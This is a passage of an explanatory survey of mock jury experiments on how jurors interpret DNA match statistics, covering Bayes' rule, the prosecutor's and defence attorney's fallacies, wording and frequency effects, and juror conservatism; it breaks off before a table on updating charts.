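# Mock jury research on scientific and statistical evidence

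## The juror's task and how researchers measure understanding

Mock jury research uses experiments to study how ordinary people decide legal cases. Researchers write or film a simulated case, have participants (mock jurors) judge it alone or in a group (a mock jury), and record their conclusions. Since the 1980s, much of this work has dealt with evidence that takes technical training to assess, such as DNA matches, studies of whether a chemical causes cancer, and economists' estimates of a plaintiff's losses. The main question is whether people without that training give such evidence roughly the weight it deserves.

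Learned Hand, later one of the best-known judges in the United States, raised this worry in 1901, before the experiments began. He asked how jurors could choose between two experts when both drew on experience the jurors lacked. Courts need the expert, he wrote, precisely because jurors are "incompetent for such a task". Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, quotes the passage and adds that judges, who decide which experts the jury may hear, are mostly in the same position. Saks (2023) describes choosing the expert who seems more credible as "more of an illusion than a solution".

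Hans points out that jurors need to understand the science only well enough to apply it to the facts of the case, not as well as an expert does. This partly answers Hand. Researchers can specify fairly exactly how much jurors need to understand about a DNA match, which makes DNA a convenient subject for experiments.

### What a DNA match means

A forensic laboratory compares DNA from a crime scene with DNA from a known person. The analyst records which variants each sample contains at certain places on the DNA, called loci, where people differ. If the two profiles agree, the analyst reports a match. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025), a chapter of the manual on science that American judges use, gives four possible explanations for a match. The defendant may be the source. The laboratory may have made a mistake, such as mixing up samples. The source may be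 a close relative with the same profile, or an unrelated person who has the same profile by coincidence.

A person can also be the source of the DNA and still be innocent. Kaye describes a homeless man whose DNA turned up on the fingernails of a murdered multi-millionaire, although the man had been in hospital at the time of the murder. Paramedics had treated him three hours before they clipped a device to the victim's finger, and police and prosecutors concluded that the paramedics had probably carried his DNA there.

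A match is usually reported with a random-match probability (RMP), the chance that a randomly chosen, unrelated person would match the crime-scene sample. The RMP covers only coincidental matches. Analysts use population samples to estimate how common each variant is, then multiply the frequencies across loci. If one person in ten has the defendant's type at each of five loci, and the types at different loci are independent, the RMP is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. Laboratories now use more loci and get far smaller probabilities, so the practice in the United Kingdom is to report nothing rarer than 1 in 1 billion.

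Many forensic scientists prefer a more general measure, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a clean DNA sample from one person, the two measures carry the same information. The profiles are certain to match if the defendant is the source, and they match with a probability equal to the RMP if an unrelated person is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the RMP, here 100,000. This calculation does not work for voices or handwriting, as Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* The same person never speaks or writes twice in exactly the same way, so the evidence is not certain to fit even the true source.

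### Bayes' rule and the one-in-eleven example

How far should the match move a juror? Bayes' rule answers this in terms of odds. A juror's odds on a hypothesis before hearing a piece of evidence are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that a million other people could have left the sample, and that before the DNA test nothing sets the defendant apart from any of them. With an RMP of 1 in 100,000, about ten of the million will match by coincidence. The defendant matches as well. He is therefore one of about eleven people with the profile, and his chance of being the source is about 1 in 11, or 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same result: prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, multiplied by 100,000, make posterior odds of 1 to 10. (This ignores relatives and laboratory error.)

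Most people find 9% surprisingly low for a one-in-100,000 match. It is low because the match is the only evidence in this case, and real cases nearly always include more. If a witness gives a description that fits the true source and only one in a thousand of the others, the million other possible sources are reduced to a thousand before the DNA is considered. The same match then makes the defendant almost certainly the source. An alibi would lower that probability.

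| Evidence apart from the DNA | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Chance that the defendant is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| A description that fits 1 in 1,000 of the others | 1 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| Enough to make the odds even | 1 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% |
| An alibi 20 times more probable if he is not the source | 1 to 20,000,000 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |

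The DNA evidence is equally strong in every row, but the probability that the defendant is the source ranges from half a per cent to near certainty. A DNA analyst cannot provide that probability because it depends on the rest of the case.

### How people misread the number

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a matching person is innocent. In the example, it turns "1 in 100,000 innocent people would match" into "there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that this man is innocent", when on the DNA alone the odds are ten to one that someone else left the sample. Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. One of them had talked to an experienced deputy district attorney who maintained that the probability of guilt is one minus the frequency of the matching trait, so that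 a blood type that 10% of people share makes the defendant 90% likely to be guilty.

In their counterexample, all lawyers own a briefcase, as does one person in ten in the general population. By the attorney's method, any man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, which is plainly wrong because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers. In the blood-type case, a juror whose initial estimate was 20% should raise it to 71%.

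The source probability error makes the same reversal about who left the sample, treating the RMP as the chance that it came from someone else. A witness can make this error without mentioning guilt. In *McDaniel v. Brown*, a rape case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2010, a DNA analyst with an RMP of 1 in 3 million agreed, at the prosecutor's prompting, to a 0.000033% chance that the defendant was not the source. The Court called the step "faulty reasoning", though it decided against the prisoner on other grounds. Judges make the error too, and Kaye quotes a federal appeals court that in 2014 wrote of "a 1-in-7.663 quadrillion chance that it came from someone else". An RMP that small makes it very unlikely that an unrelated person has the same profile, but the court's wording is misleading because it also appears to rule out relatives and laboratory mistakes, which the RMP does not cover.

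The opposite mistake is the defence attorney's fallacy, which treats a match as worthless because other people would match too. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007) prefer the name "relevance fallacy" in *Statistics in the Jury Box*. In the example, about ten other people do match, and without other evidence the defendant is only one of eleven. But the DNA is still relevant, because it has raised the chance that he is the source from one in a million to one in eleven, and nobody has any reason to suspect most of the other ten. How often people make each of these mistakes varies a great deal with the wording of the testimony and the task.

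### Four kinds of study

Most experiments on match statistics use written cases. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students the story of a masked man who robbed a liquor store. The students estimated the probability that the suspect was guilty. They then read that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair inside the robber's ski mask and that such hair occurs in 2% of people, and estimated the probability again. Half the students read a version that presented the 2% as the chance that an innocent man would match, while the other half read one that presented it as a share of the population and gave the number of people with such hair in a city of a million. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

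Written experiments are cheap and let researchers isolate one factor at a time, but they are very unlike real trials. Kaye and colleagues complain that the participants are often college students, that the scientific testimony is very short, and that most of the studies include no deliberation. Most researchers still use the written format. Of the 17 papers on likelihood ratios that Morrison and colleagues review, 15 presented everything in writing.

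Filmed trials with deliberation come closer to the juror's real task. Kaye and colleagues recruited 480 people in Wilmington, Delaware, who had answered a jury summons but whom the court did not need that day. They watched a 70-minute film of a robbery trial with a DNA expert on each side, then deliberated in juries of eight until they agreed or gave up. They filled in questionnaires at the start, after the film and after deliberation, so the researchers could see what discussion changed. Deliberation reduces the effective sample size, because jurors who have discussed the case together are no longer independent and 480 people make only 60 juries.

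Randomised field experiments use real trials. For example, judges allow jurors to take notes in some randomly chosen trials but not in others, and the jurors answer questions afterwards. Researchers cannot alter the evidence in a real trial, so this design suits questions about procedure.

Finally, researchers observe real juries without intervening. They ask the presiding judge what verdict he or she would have given, survey the jurors, relate verdicts to the strength of the evidence, and in rare cases record the deliberations. Because researchers don't control the conditions of these trials, it is hard to tell what caused a verdict. Researchers also disagree about whether mock trials predict what real juries do.

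### What counts as understanding

Recall is the easiest thing to test. Researchers can ask jurors whether the expert said 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. A juror can answer correctly and still mistake that number for the probability that the defendant is innocent.

Questions with right and wrong answers test understanding more deeply, but they are harder to write than they seem. In one experiment that Morrison and colleagues discuss, participants received a fingerprint examiner's likelihood ratio and then judged whether it was correct to say that there was more than a 50% chance that the mark belonged to the suspect. The experimenters counted the answer "correct" as an instance of the prosecutor's fallacy, because the examiner had spoken only about the probability of the evidence. But a participant might have combined the testimony with their own prior odds, as Bayes' rule requires, and arrived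 at a probability above 50%.

Sensitivity means giving more weight to stronger evidence. Morrison and colleagues regard it as a low standard that is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A juror whose probability estimate rises from 50% to 60% with a random match probability of 1 in 100, and from 50% to 65% with one of 1 in a million, counts as sensitive despite missing nearly all of the difference in strength between the two.

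Agreement with Bayes' rule, which some researchers call orthodoxy, is a much higher standard. To measure it, researchers ask participants for a probability before and after the evidence, convert both to odds, and divide the posterior odds by the prior odds. The result is the effective likelihood ratio, the weight the participant gave the evidence. A mock juror who moves from 20% to 50% has gone from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, so the effective likelihood ratio is 4. If the expert reported a likelihood ratio of 100,000, the juror has changed their mind far less than Bayes' rule requires, which is called conservatism.

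Some of that shortfall may come from the measurement. Morrison and colleagues note that participants who answer in whole percentages between 1 and 99 cannot produce an effective likelihood ratio above 9,801, however well they reason. People may also avoid giving very low initial probabilities, which makes their later revisions look too small. To get around this, Thompson and Schumann ran a second experiment in which a fictional detective put the probability of guilt at 10% and students said how far the detective should revise it. Seven of the 17 papers also presented likelihood ratios about who left the trace but then asked about guilt, and a juror may accept that the defendant left a footprint without accepting that he committed the crime.

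Jurors' doubts about the laboratory also affect how much weight they should give a match. The false-positive rate is how often a laboratory reports a match when the samples come from different people. A juror who believes this rate is 1 in 1,000 should treat a reported match with an RMP of 1 in 100,000 as having a likelihood ratio of about 990. Researchers who compare that with the expert's figure of 100,000 would judge the juror far too conservative, even though the juror reasoned correctly.

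Coherence means avoiding logical errors, above all the fallacies. Researchers either show people a fallacious statement and ask whether it is right, or check whether people's estimates match what the fallacy would produce. Thompson and Schumann used the second method. They counted a final estimate of exactly 98% in the ski-mask case as the prosecutor's fallacy, and an estimate that stayed the same after the hair evidence as the defence attorney's. This coding can mistake other reasoning for a fallacy. A student who began at even odds and applied Bayes' rule to the 2% figure would also arrive at 98%, and one who distrusted hair comparison altogether would have a reason not to change their estimate. The explanations the researchers collected afterwards helped, because the two common rationales among students who had answered 98% were both versions of the prosecutor's fallacy. Morrison and colleagues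 recommend writing cases in which the prior odds are well below even, so that the correct answer differs from the fallacious one.

Researchers also measure, though less often, consistency (whether jurors give equal weight to evidence of equal strength) and ability (whether they can apply what they have heard to a new problem).

The parties care about the verdict, but it is a poor measure of understanding. In the DNA example with the witness's description, a juror who reasons correctly arrives at a probability of 99% and one who commits the prosecutor's fallacy arrives at 99.999%, so both will probably convict. If the DNA is the only evidence, a juror who reasons correctly arrives at 9% and acquits, but so does a juror who dismisses the match altogether. An error changes a juror's verdict only if it moves their estimate across their threshold for reasonable doubt, which differs from juror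 to juror.

In a mock trial, researchers can present the same case to two groups with the statistic worded differently. If the groups convict at different rates, the wording made a difference, but researchers cannot tell from the rates alone which group understood the statistic better. In real trials, researchers rarely have a correct answer to check the verdict against. Hans observes that many trials have no single correct verdict, because the outcome depends on the credibility of witnesses and how jurors interpret disputed facts, as well as on the science. In the American lawsuits over whether the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer, some juries have found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer, and a judge who presided over one of the trials saw credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate. Using the judge's view as the standard is of limited help, since only about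 7% of federal judges have a degree in science or technology.

Jurors can fail to understand scientific evidence and still decide sensibly. Hans recounts a trade secrets case, which the legal sociologist Richard Lempert described, where the chemistry seemed to mystify the jury. Lempert still found every juror's preferred verdict but one "eminently sensible", because a fair decision in that case did not require understanding the chemistry as a scientist would.

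## Written-case experiments on match statistics and their misreading

In Thompson and Schumann's ski-mask case, the wording of one sentence in the expert's testimony changed the average estimate of guilt by nearly 20 percentage points. Before the hair evidence, the students put the probability of guilt at 25% on average. Half of them then read that the suspect's hair would have a 2% chance of matching if he were innocent. The other half read that 2% of the population had matching hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

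| After the hair evidence | Suspect wording (72 students) | Population wording (72 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 16 (22%) | 3 (4%) |
| Defence attorney's fallacy | 6 (8%) | 12 (17%) |
| Neither | 50 (69%) | 57 (79%) |

The difference in how often students committed the prosecutor's fallacy is too large to put down to chance, while the difference for the defence attorney's fallacy is only suggestive. The prosecutor's fallacy explains only part of the gap between the averages, which would still be about 65% and 51% without the students who answered exactly 98%. The wording therefore also affected students who did not commit that fallacy.

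Neither group gave the hair enough weight. Thompson and Schumann applied Bayes' rule to each student's first estimate, and the results averaged 93%. The students who read the suspect wording came closer to that figure, even though they committed the prosecutor's fallacy five times as often. The fallacy pushes estimates up, so it can partly offset a general tendency to leave them too low.

### Arguments from each side

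Real jurors also hear lawyers argue about what a statistic means, so Thompson and Schumann gave 73 students two bad arguments to judge. In the case the students read, a murder victim had wounded the killer, who left blood of a type that one person in 100 has. A detective noticed that one of the victim's neighbours was wearing a bandage and put the probability that the neighbour was guilty at 10%. The neighbour turned out to have the rare blood type. By Bayes' rule, the detective should have raised his estimate to 92%.

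The prosecution argued that because only 1% of people have this blood type, there is a 1% chance that someone else committed the crime and a 99% chance that the suspect did, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. The defence argued that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have the blood type, so the match shows only that the suspect is one of 2,000 possible culprits and has very little relevance. Every student read both arguments, half in each order, and gave an opinion and a revised estimate after each one.

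Fifty students (68%) called the defence argument correct, and 21 (29%) called the prosecution argument correct. Fourteen accepted both, although the probability of guilt is 99% under the prosecution argument and 1 in 2,000 under the defence argument. Sixteen rejected both.

The estimates favoured the defence even more strongly. Forty-eight students (66%) said at least once that the detective should stay at 10%, while only three ever answered 99%. The average revised estimate was 28%, and even the students who thought the detective should raise his estimate averaged only 43%. The order of the arguments also affected the estimates. Students who read the prosecution argument first averaged 42%, which fell to 29% after they read the defence argument. Those who read the defence argument first averaged 18%, which rose only to 20% after they read the prosecution argument.

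It is hard to tell how much of this the arguments caused, because the experiment had no group that read neither argument. Of the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution argument, 18 left the estimate at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students noticed something "fishy" about the argument and disregarded the blood evidence as well. But some of them may have been unsure how to revise someone else's hunch.

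Judges have also found the defence argument persuasive. In *People v. Robinson* (1970), New York's highest court held that a match on type A blood had "no probative value" because so many people have it. Type A occurs in about 40% of people, so a match is weak evidence, but it still rules out the other 60%. Thompson (1989) recounts in *Are Juries Competent to Evaluate Statistical Evidence?* that the court disavowed the ruling in 1985.

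### Why the fallacy rates vary so much

Kaye and colleagues put the rates in earlier studies at about 0.3% to 22% for the prosecutor's fallacy and 7% to 17% for the defence attorney's fallacy. The top of each range matches the rate found in the ski-mask experiment, but the 66% from the murder case is far higher.

Wording explains some of the variation in reported rates, as the ski-mask case shows, but how researchers test for the fallacy matters at least as much. In the murder case, 29% of the students endorsed the prosecutor's fallacy when they read it, but only 4% of the same students, in the same half hour, gave the estimate that follows from it. A researcher could report either figure as the rate of the fallacy.

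Using one exact number to identify the fallacy also has problems. It misses a student who reasons fallaciously but lowers the answer to 95% to allow for laboratory error. Thompson and Schumann point out that when the matching trait is very rare, the fallacious and correct answers are often too close to tell apart. The two answers still differ clearly when there is almost no other evidence, as in the one-in-eleven example. The fallacy can also favour the defendant. If the other evidence makes guilt 80% likely and one person in ten shares the blood type, the prosecutor's fallacy gives a 90% probability of guilt, while Bayes' rule gives 98%.

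Undervaluation is a steadier finding. Kaye and colleagues report that participants' estimates fall fairly consistently below the figure that Bayes' rule gives. They also report that the defence attorney's fallacy is more common than the prosecutor's fallacy, as it was in their own mock trial.

### One suspect or a whole city

Unlike the suspect wording, the population wording both mentions other people and includes a head count. Jonathan Koehler, a decision researcher who had consulted for O.J. Simpson's defence, set out to learn which features of a match statistic make it persuasive.

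*Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) describes the experiments, which Koehler published in 2001. Some mock jurors read that the suspect would have a 0.1% probability of matching the blood if he were not its source. Others read that one in 1,000 people in Houston who were not the source would also match. The case was otherwise identical, according to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), an early report of the results. Times Higher Education reports that 56% of the mock jurors who read the probability thought the suspect was 99% likely to be the source, compared with 10% of those who read the frequency. More than a third of those who read the frequency thought he was 99% likely not to be the source.

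Either belief could be reasonable on its own. An RMP of 1 in 1,000 means a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A juror should therefore be 99% sure if the rest of the case makes the suspect about 9% likely to be the source. The juror should be less than 1% sure if the rest of the case puts that chance below about 1 in 100,000. But both groups had read the same case, so a difference this large must come from the wording.

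Koehler also tested two mixed versions, one with a frequency for the suspect ("one in one thousand") and one with a percentage of the people in Houston. Conviction rates for both fell between the extremes. Verdicts therefore seem to depend on both whom the statistic is about and whether it is written as "0.1%" or "1 in 1,000".

Koehler and Macchi (2004), in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, explain these results with a theory they call exemplar cueing, which holds that people give more weight to an unlikely event when they can easily think of examples of it. In a DNA case, the unlikely event is a coincidental match, and the examples are other people who would match. The more easily jurors can imagine such people, the more seriously they take the possibility of coincidence and the less persuasive they find the DNA evidence.

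The theory requires that the statistic be about a group of people and that the group be large enough to contain at least one coincidental match. The expected number of matches is the number of people multiplied by the frequency of the profile. If the frequency is 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 50 in a city of 5 million but only 0.005 in a town of 500, so the town is too small to meet the second condition.

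Koehler and Macchi tested this with a written murder case and a DNA profile of that frequency. They varied the size of the place where the investigators believed the murderer lived, whether the statistic was about the suspect or about people in the town, and whether it appeared as "0.001%" or "1 in 100,000". This made eight versions. The theory predicts that the numerical form makes no difference and that the evidence will seem weaker in only one of the four remaining combinations:

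| Statistic about | Town of 500 | City of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | More convincing | More convincing |
| People in the town | More convincing | Less convincing |

The two researchers report in *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"* (Koehler and Macchi, 2009) that the results fitted these predictions. Part of this pattern is rational. If the DNA were the only evidence, the suspect in the town of 500 would be about 99.5% likely to be the source, while the suspect in the city would be one of about 51 matching people, with a 2% chance of being the source. Jurors should therefore find the match far weaker in the city, whichever sentence they read. According to the theory, only those who read the population wording take the size of the place into account, so that wording is better on this point.

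Jurors' responses in a second experiment are harder to defend as good reasoning. Mock jurors read the same frequency as "0.1 out of 100", "1 out of 1,000" or "2 out of 2,000". Nobody can picture a tenth of a person, and the DNA evidence impressed jurors significantly more when the first number was a fraction. This result is probably the cleanest evidence for exemplar cueing, because neither the target nor the strength of the evidence changed.

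Other psychologists think the numerical format explains most of the effect. Newell, Mitchell and Hayes (2008), in *Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries*, asked people about matters outside the law, such as buying a lottery ticket or joining a trial of laser treatment. Frequencies such as "20 out of 2,000" made unlikely outcomes easier to imagine than percentages did, but the experiments gave exemplar cueing only limited support. Koehler and Macchi object that these questions were about a single target, such as the one ticket a person was about to buy, and that their theory predicts no cueing in such cases. They add that a 1% chance is too high to test a theory about very rare events. In *Missing the target* (2009), Newell and colleagues reply that their experiments did address the core of the theory and that the idea of a "target" needs clarifying.

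The objection about single targets seems fair, but it does not rule out the rival explanation. In Koehler and Macchi's own murder case, frequencies were somewhat less persuasive than percentages, as Newell and colleagues would expect, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.077).

A later and much smaller test adds little. Cowley (2017), in *'The Innocent v The Fickle Few'*, tried to cue exemplars with a single word, telling some of 64 participants that the suspect would "nonetheless" match if he were not the source. When there was no evidence contradicting the DNA, 69% of those who read the word chose "guilty", compared with 63% of those who did not, but each group had only 16 people. Both versions of the sentence were about the suspect, so by Koehler and Macchi's definition neither should have cued exemplars.

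### Natural frequencies

The research so far concerns how persuasive a statistic is. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether a different format would help people calculate. They favour natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single population that have not been converted into percentages.

Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000), in *Communicating Statistical Information*, illustrate the idea with a test for bowel cancer. The task is to work out how likely someone who tests positive is to have the cancer. In percentages, 0.3% of people have the cancer, the test detects 50% of cancers, and 3% of healthy people test positive. In natural frequencies, 30 out of every 10,000 people have the cancer and 15 of them test positive, as do about 300 of the 9,970 healthy people. So 15 of the 315 people who test positive have cancer, or about 5%. One of 24 physicians given the percentages answered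 correctly, compared with 16 of another 24 given the natural frequencies. The counts include the base rate (how common the cancer is), so the only calculation left is to divide 15 by 315.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method in Germany with 127 advanced law students and 27 professionals who would soon qualify as judges. Participants read two realistic files on rape cases. In one, the victim had identified the defendant without complete certainty, and his DNA then matched. In the other, the police had found the defendant through a DNA database and had little other evidence against him. Each participant read one file with probabilities and the other with natural frequencies.

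Both versions began with 10 million men who fitted the description of the rapist. In the probability version, a random man had a 0.0001% chance of having the DNA profile, and a man without it had a 0.001% chance of being reported as a match by mistake. In the frequency version, about 10 of the men would have the profile, and about 100 others would appear to match because of laboratory error. About 110 men would therefore be reported as matches, so a man reported as a match has a 10 in 110 (9%) chance of having the profile and a 1 in 110 (0.9%) chance of being the source. Hoffrage and colleagues, who first reported the experiment, give a much higher laboratory error rate of about 0.3%, which would make both chances far smaller.

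| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Law students who correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source | Under 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who did | 13% | 68% |
| Law students who voted guilty | 55% | 33% |
| Professionals who voted guilty | 45% | 32% |

Lack of effort does not explain the failures. Most participants spent about two hours on the files, and bonuses for correct answers made no difference to some of the students. Half the participants had worked with natural frequencies just before they saw the probabilities, but that did not prevent the errors either. In the probability version, 50% to 60% of the answers came from subtracting the frequency of the profile from 100%. This is the source probability error, and it was far more common among people with legal training than the prosecutor's fallacy was among Thompson and Schumann's undergraduates.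 The participants were asked about the source, which leads to this error more directly than a question about guilt does.

Kaye, who edited the journal, observed in his preface to the issue that the frequency version turned percentages into whole numbers and also gave participants the numbers of true and false matches, so they only had to add and divide. The participants who read probabilities had to work out those numbers themselves. The experiment therefore shows that doing most of the calculation for people helps them, but not that writing "1 in 1,000,000" instead of "0.0001%" would help by itself.

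### Better arithmetic and weaker evidence

In both Koehler's experiments and the German one, the formats that improved people's arithmetic also made the DNA evidence less persuasive. Koehler asked mock jurors how many other people in a city of 500,000 would match a one-in-1,000 profile. Among those who had read a frequency, 61% correctly answered 500, compared with 42% of those who had read a probability.

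For the German database file, it is reasonable to conclude that jurors convict less often once they understand the numbers. With hardly any other evidence, a defendant who is one of about 110 matching men should be acquitted, and natural frequencies made that clear to more people.

The answer of 1 in 110 does not fit the file with the victim's identification, because it assumes, as Kaye also noted, that all 10 million men are equally likely to be the source. The identification makes this man more likely than the others. If it makes him even 1% likely to be the source, the match should raise that to about 99.9%, because a man who is not the source has only about a 1 in 92,000 chance of matching, by coincidence or by mistake. A participant who acquitted because of the 1 in 110 figure would have calculated it correctly but been wrong to use it for this file. It is not clear how many did this.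 But guilty verdicts were not significantly more common in the file with the identification than in the database file, so participants seem to have made little use of the identification.

The same thing happened in the ski-mask case. The police had caught the suspect near the shop, and he fitted the clerk's description, so the correct estimates were high. With the population wording, the students' estimates fell further below the correct ones.

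Population wordings lead jurors to give a match less weight, whether or not it deserves less. This protects defendants when there is little other evidence against them, but it encourages jurors to neglect the match when there is a good deal more. Suspect wordings carry the opposite risk, that jurors will give the match too much weight, and this risk is greatest when the DNA is nearly the only evidence. Neither wording helps jurors combine the match with the other evidence, which is the most important step.

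Thompson and Schumann still thought that courts should prefer the population wording. They proposed forbidding experts to give the chance that an innocent defendant would match, and requiring them to state the percentage of people who match and how many such people are in the area. They accepted that more jurors would then ignore the evidence, but argued that these jurors would be no more likely to reach a wrong verdict than if the court had excluded it, whereas jurors who overrate a match may convict an innocent person. This is a good argument about whether to admit a statistic, but it is less helpful once a court has decided to admit one, because a juror who dismisses strong evidence may acquit a guilty defendant whom they would have convicted if it had been explained better.

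## Experiments on how much weight DNA matches and laboratory errors receive

Jurors may overrate a forensic match or dismiss it, and which mistake should worry courts more depends partly on which is more common. Lawyers argued about this for more than a decade before anyone ran an experiment. In 1970 Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley warned that jurors would give forensic matches too little weight unless someone taught them Bayes' rule, relying on psychology experiments in which people changed their minds less than the rule requires. Laurence Tribe replied in 1971 that jurors would make the opposite mistake and confuse a one-in-a-thousand figure with the probability that the defendant was innocent. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, trace the later experiments to this exchange.

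The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed with Tribe. In *State v. Carlson* (1978), a rape and murder case, a hair expert had told the jury that there was only one chance in 4,500 that someone other than the defendant had left the head hairs on the victim. This is the source probability error, and Thompson points out that the expert had no basis for the claim. But the court objected to any use of statistics, because of their "potentially exaggerated impact" on jurors. In a 1987 rape case it let the jury hear how common each of the matching blood markers was, but not that only 3.6% of people have all of them. In 1994 the court allowed frequency statistics for DNA.

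Michael Saks and Robert Kidd called Tribe's argument "a Swiss cheese of assumptions" and thought the real difficulty would be getting jurors to use statistics at all. Part of their evidence was a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. In the city where it happened, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who gets the colour right 80% of the time says the cab was blue. People typically answer that the cab is 80% likely to be blue, but the correct figure is 41%, because out of every 100 cabs the witness would correctly call 12 blue and mistake 17 green ones for blue.

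Thompson doubts that this result carries over to forensic matches, because the share of blue cabs sets the prior odds, whereas the frequency of a blood type determines the strength of the new evidence. The cab problem does give Tribe some support. People who ignore the share of blue cabs trust the witness too much, and a juror who ignored the weakness of the rest of the case would likewise trust a DNA match too much.

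### Comparing jurors with Bayes' rule

Most experimenters asked people to estimate the likelihood of guilt before and after learning of a match, then compared the change with what Bayes' rule requires. In Thompson's example, a juror thinks a suspect is 20% likely to be guilty, then learns that he shares the perpetrator's genetic markers, which 5% of people have. Under Bayes' rule, the juror should raise that estimate to 83%. A juror who raises it only to 60% is treating the match as if its likelihood ratio were 6 instead of 20.

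Thompson says that researchers using this method look for jurors whose figures are far from the correct one, and for jurors who respond to weak and strong evidence in much the same way. The researchers do not expect jurors to give the exact figure, and they do not count any starting point as a mistake.

Kaye and colleagues describe two errors that could lead a juror to give a DNA match less weight than the statistics support. In misperception, the juror underestimates the strength of the match. In misaggregation, the juror understands its strength but combines it badly with the other evidence. A juror may also give the match less weight because they doubt that the laboratory did the test correctly, which is not an error. Much of the later dispute is about how many jurors have this doubt.

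### The evidence for conservatism

By 1989 Thompson had counted six experiments in which people, on average, raised their estimates of guilt by less than Bayes' rule requires. Goodman (1986), in *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, reported one of the earliest. She gave 233 psychology students a case in which the defendant's blood type matched blood from the crime scene. Depending on the version, the students were told that 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of people have that type, or were given no figure. They gave the statistic more weight than the other facts in the case, but still less than Bayes' rule requires. They also failed to distinguish between 5% and 1%. Under the rule, a juror whose initial estimate of guilt is 20% should raise it to 83% if 5% of people have the blood type, and to 96% if 1% do.

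Goodman then gave 223 jurors a suspected arson case in which the forensic evidence came from gasoline samples. Neither the format of the statistic ("1 in 1,000" or "0.1%") nor a visual aid showing the test results significantly affected their verdicts. In both studies, many participants answered questions about the statistic incorrectly, but Goodman found no evidence that they were prone to the prosecutor's fallacy.

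Statistics had even less effect in *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process* (Faigman and Baglioni, 1988), in which 180 continuing-education students read a realistic trial transcript. In the transcript, an expert reported how common a blood group was and used Bayes' rule to explain what the match meant. Most of the students "virtually ignored" both the statistic and the explanation.

There were two exceptions. Students did respond to the statistic when it was most informative, which was when the blood group was AB. Thompson puts AB at 4% of people and type O at 44%, so for a juror at even odds, a match on AB should raise the probability to 96%, while a match on type O should raise it only to 69%. Students also made more use of the statistic if they had stated a prior probability. Nobody asks real jurors for one, so if the question itself makes people attend to the statistic, before-and-after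 experiments may understate how often real jurors neglect it.

Thompson describes an experiment he ran with Schumann that used a comparison group to estimate the starting point. The 116 participants watched a four-hour film based on the transcripts of a California murder trial. In most versions, the defendant's blood matched blood at the scene on markers that 2% of people have. The comparison group saw a version without this evidence. Before deliberation, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they voted guilty. After deliberation, average estimates of the probability of guilt were between 51% and 59% in all but one group. Using Bayes' rule to combine the comparison group's estimate with the blood match gives a probability of more than 90%.

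The one group that came close, at 85%, had heard the prosecutor use the prosecutor's fallacy without any reply from the defence. Thompson wonders what courts should do if the only way to make jurors give a match its proper weight is to "trick them with fallacious statistical arguments". But with about four juries in each group, the experiment was too small to show that this is the only way.

Other filmed trials produced a much smaller shortfall. Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Jurors' Use of Probabilistic Evidence*, showed each of 189 people one of 16 versions of a condensed trial and questioned them after each of the four witnesses and again at the end. The versions differed in seven respects, including the strength of the statistical evidence, the strength of the other evidence, and whether the jurors heard fallacious arguments or instruction in Bayes' rule. Only the strength of the two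 kinds of evidence affected the verdicts. On average the jurors used the statistics slightly too little, but this average hid large individual errors, with some jurors using them far too much and others far too little, even after instruction.

Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, found a larger shortfall in a written rape case with 256 participants. The victim was "pretty sure" that the defendant was her attacker, and his DNA matched. Some participants learned that the profile occurred in 1 person in 100 and others in 1 in 1,000, but this difference had no detectable effect on their estimates or verdicts. For about a third of the participants, the expert went beyond what DNA can establish and said that the defendant was 100 or 1,000 times more likely to be the source than not, which means a probability of at least 99%. These participants put the probability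 at 80% on average, and 41% of them convicted.

Koehler suggests that jurors may average pieces of evidence instead of accumulating them. A juror who finds the DNA 99% convincing and the victim's identification 60% convincing might settle on about 80%. Under Bayes' rule, even an identification that points only weakly towards the defendant should raise the probability above what the DNA alone would justify. Koehler's experiment did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that some participants believed the expert in the experiment, who told them that there is "always room for error".

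### Jury-pool members and updating charts

Dale Nance and Scott Morris ran two studies with members of an Illinois jury pool, who are a better stand-in for real jurors than students are. In both studies, the participants undervalued the match. The matching type in the 2002 study occurred in 4% of people. *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (2005) used a much rarer type, with a random match probability of 1 in 40,000.

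Nance and Morris also tried different ways of presenting and explaining the number, including charts that show how to update. Such a chart lists possible opinions about the case before the match and gives the opinion that should follow each one. Jurors can then apply Bayes' rule without doing any arithmetic, and the expert does not have to say how strong the other evidence is. For the two RMPs, Bayes' rule gives:

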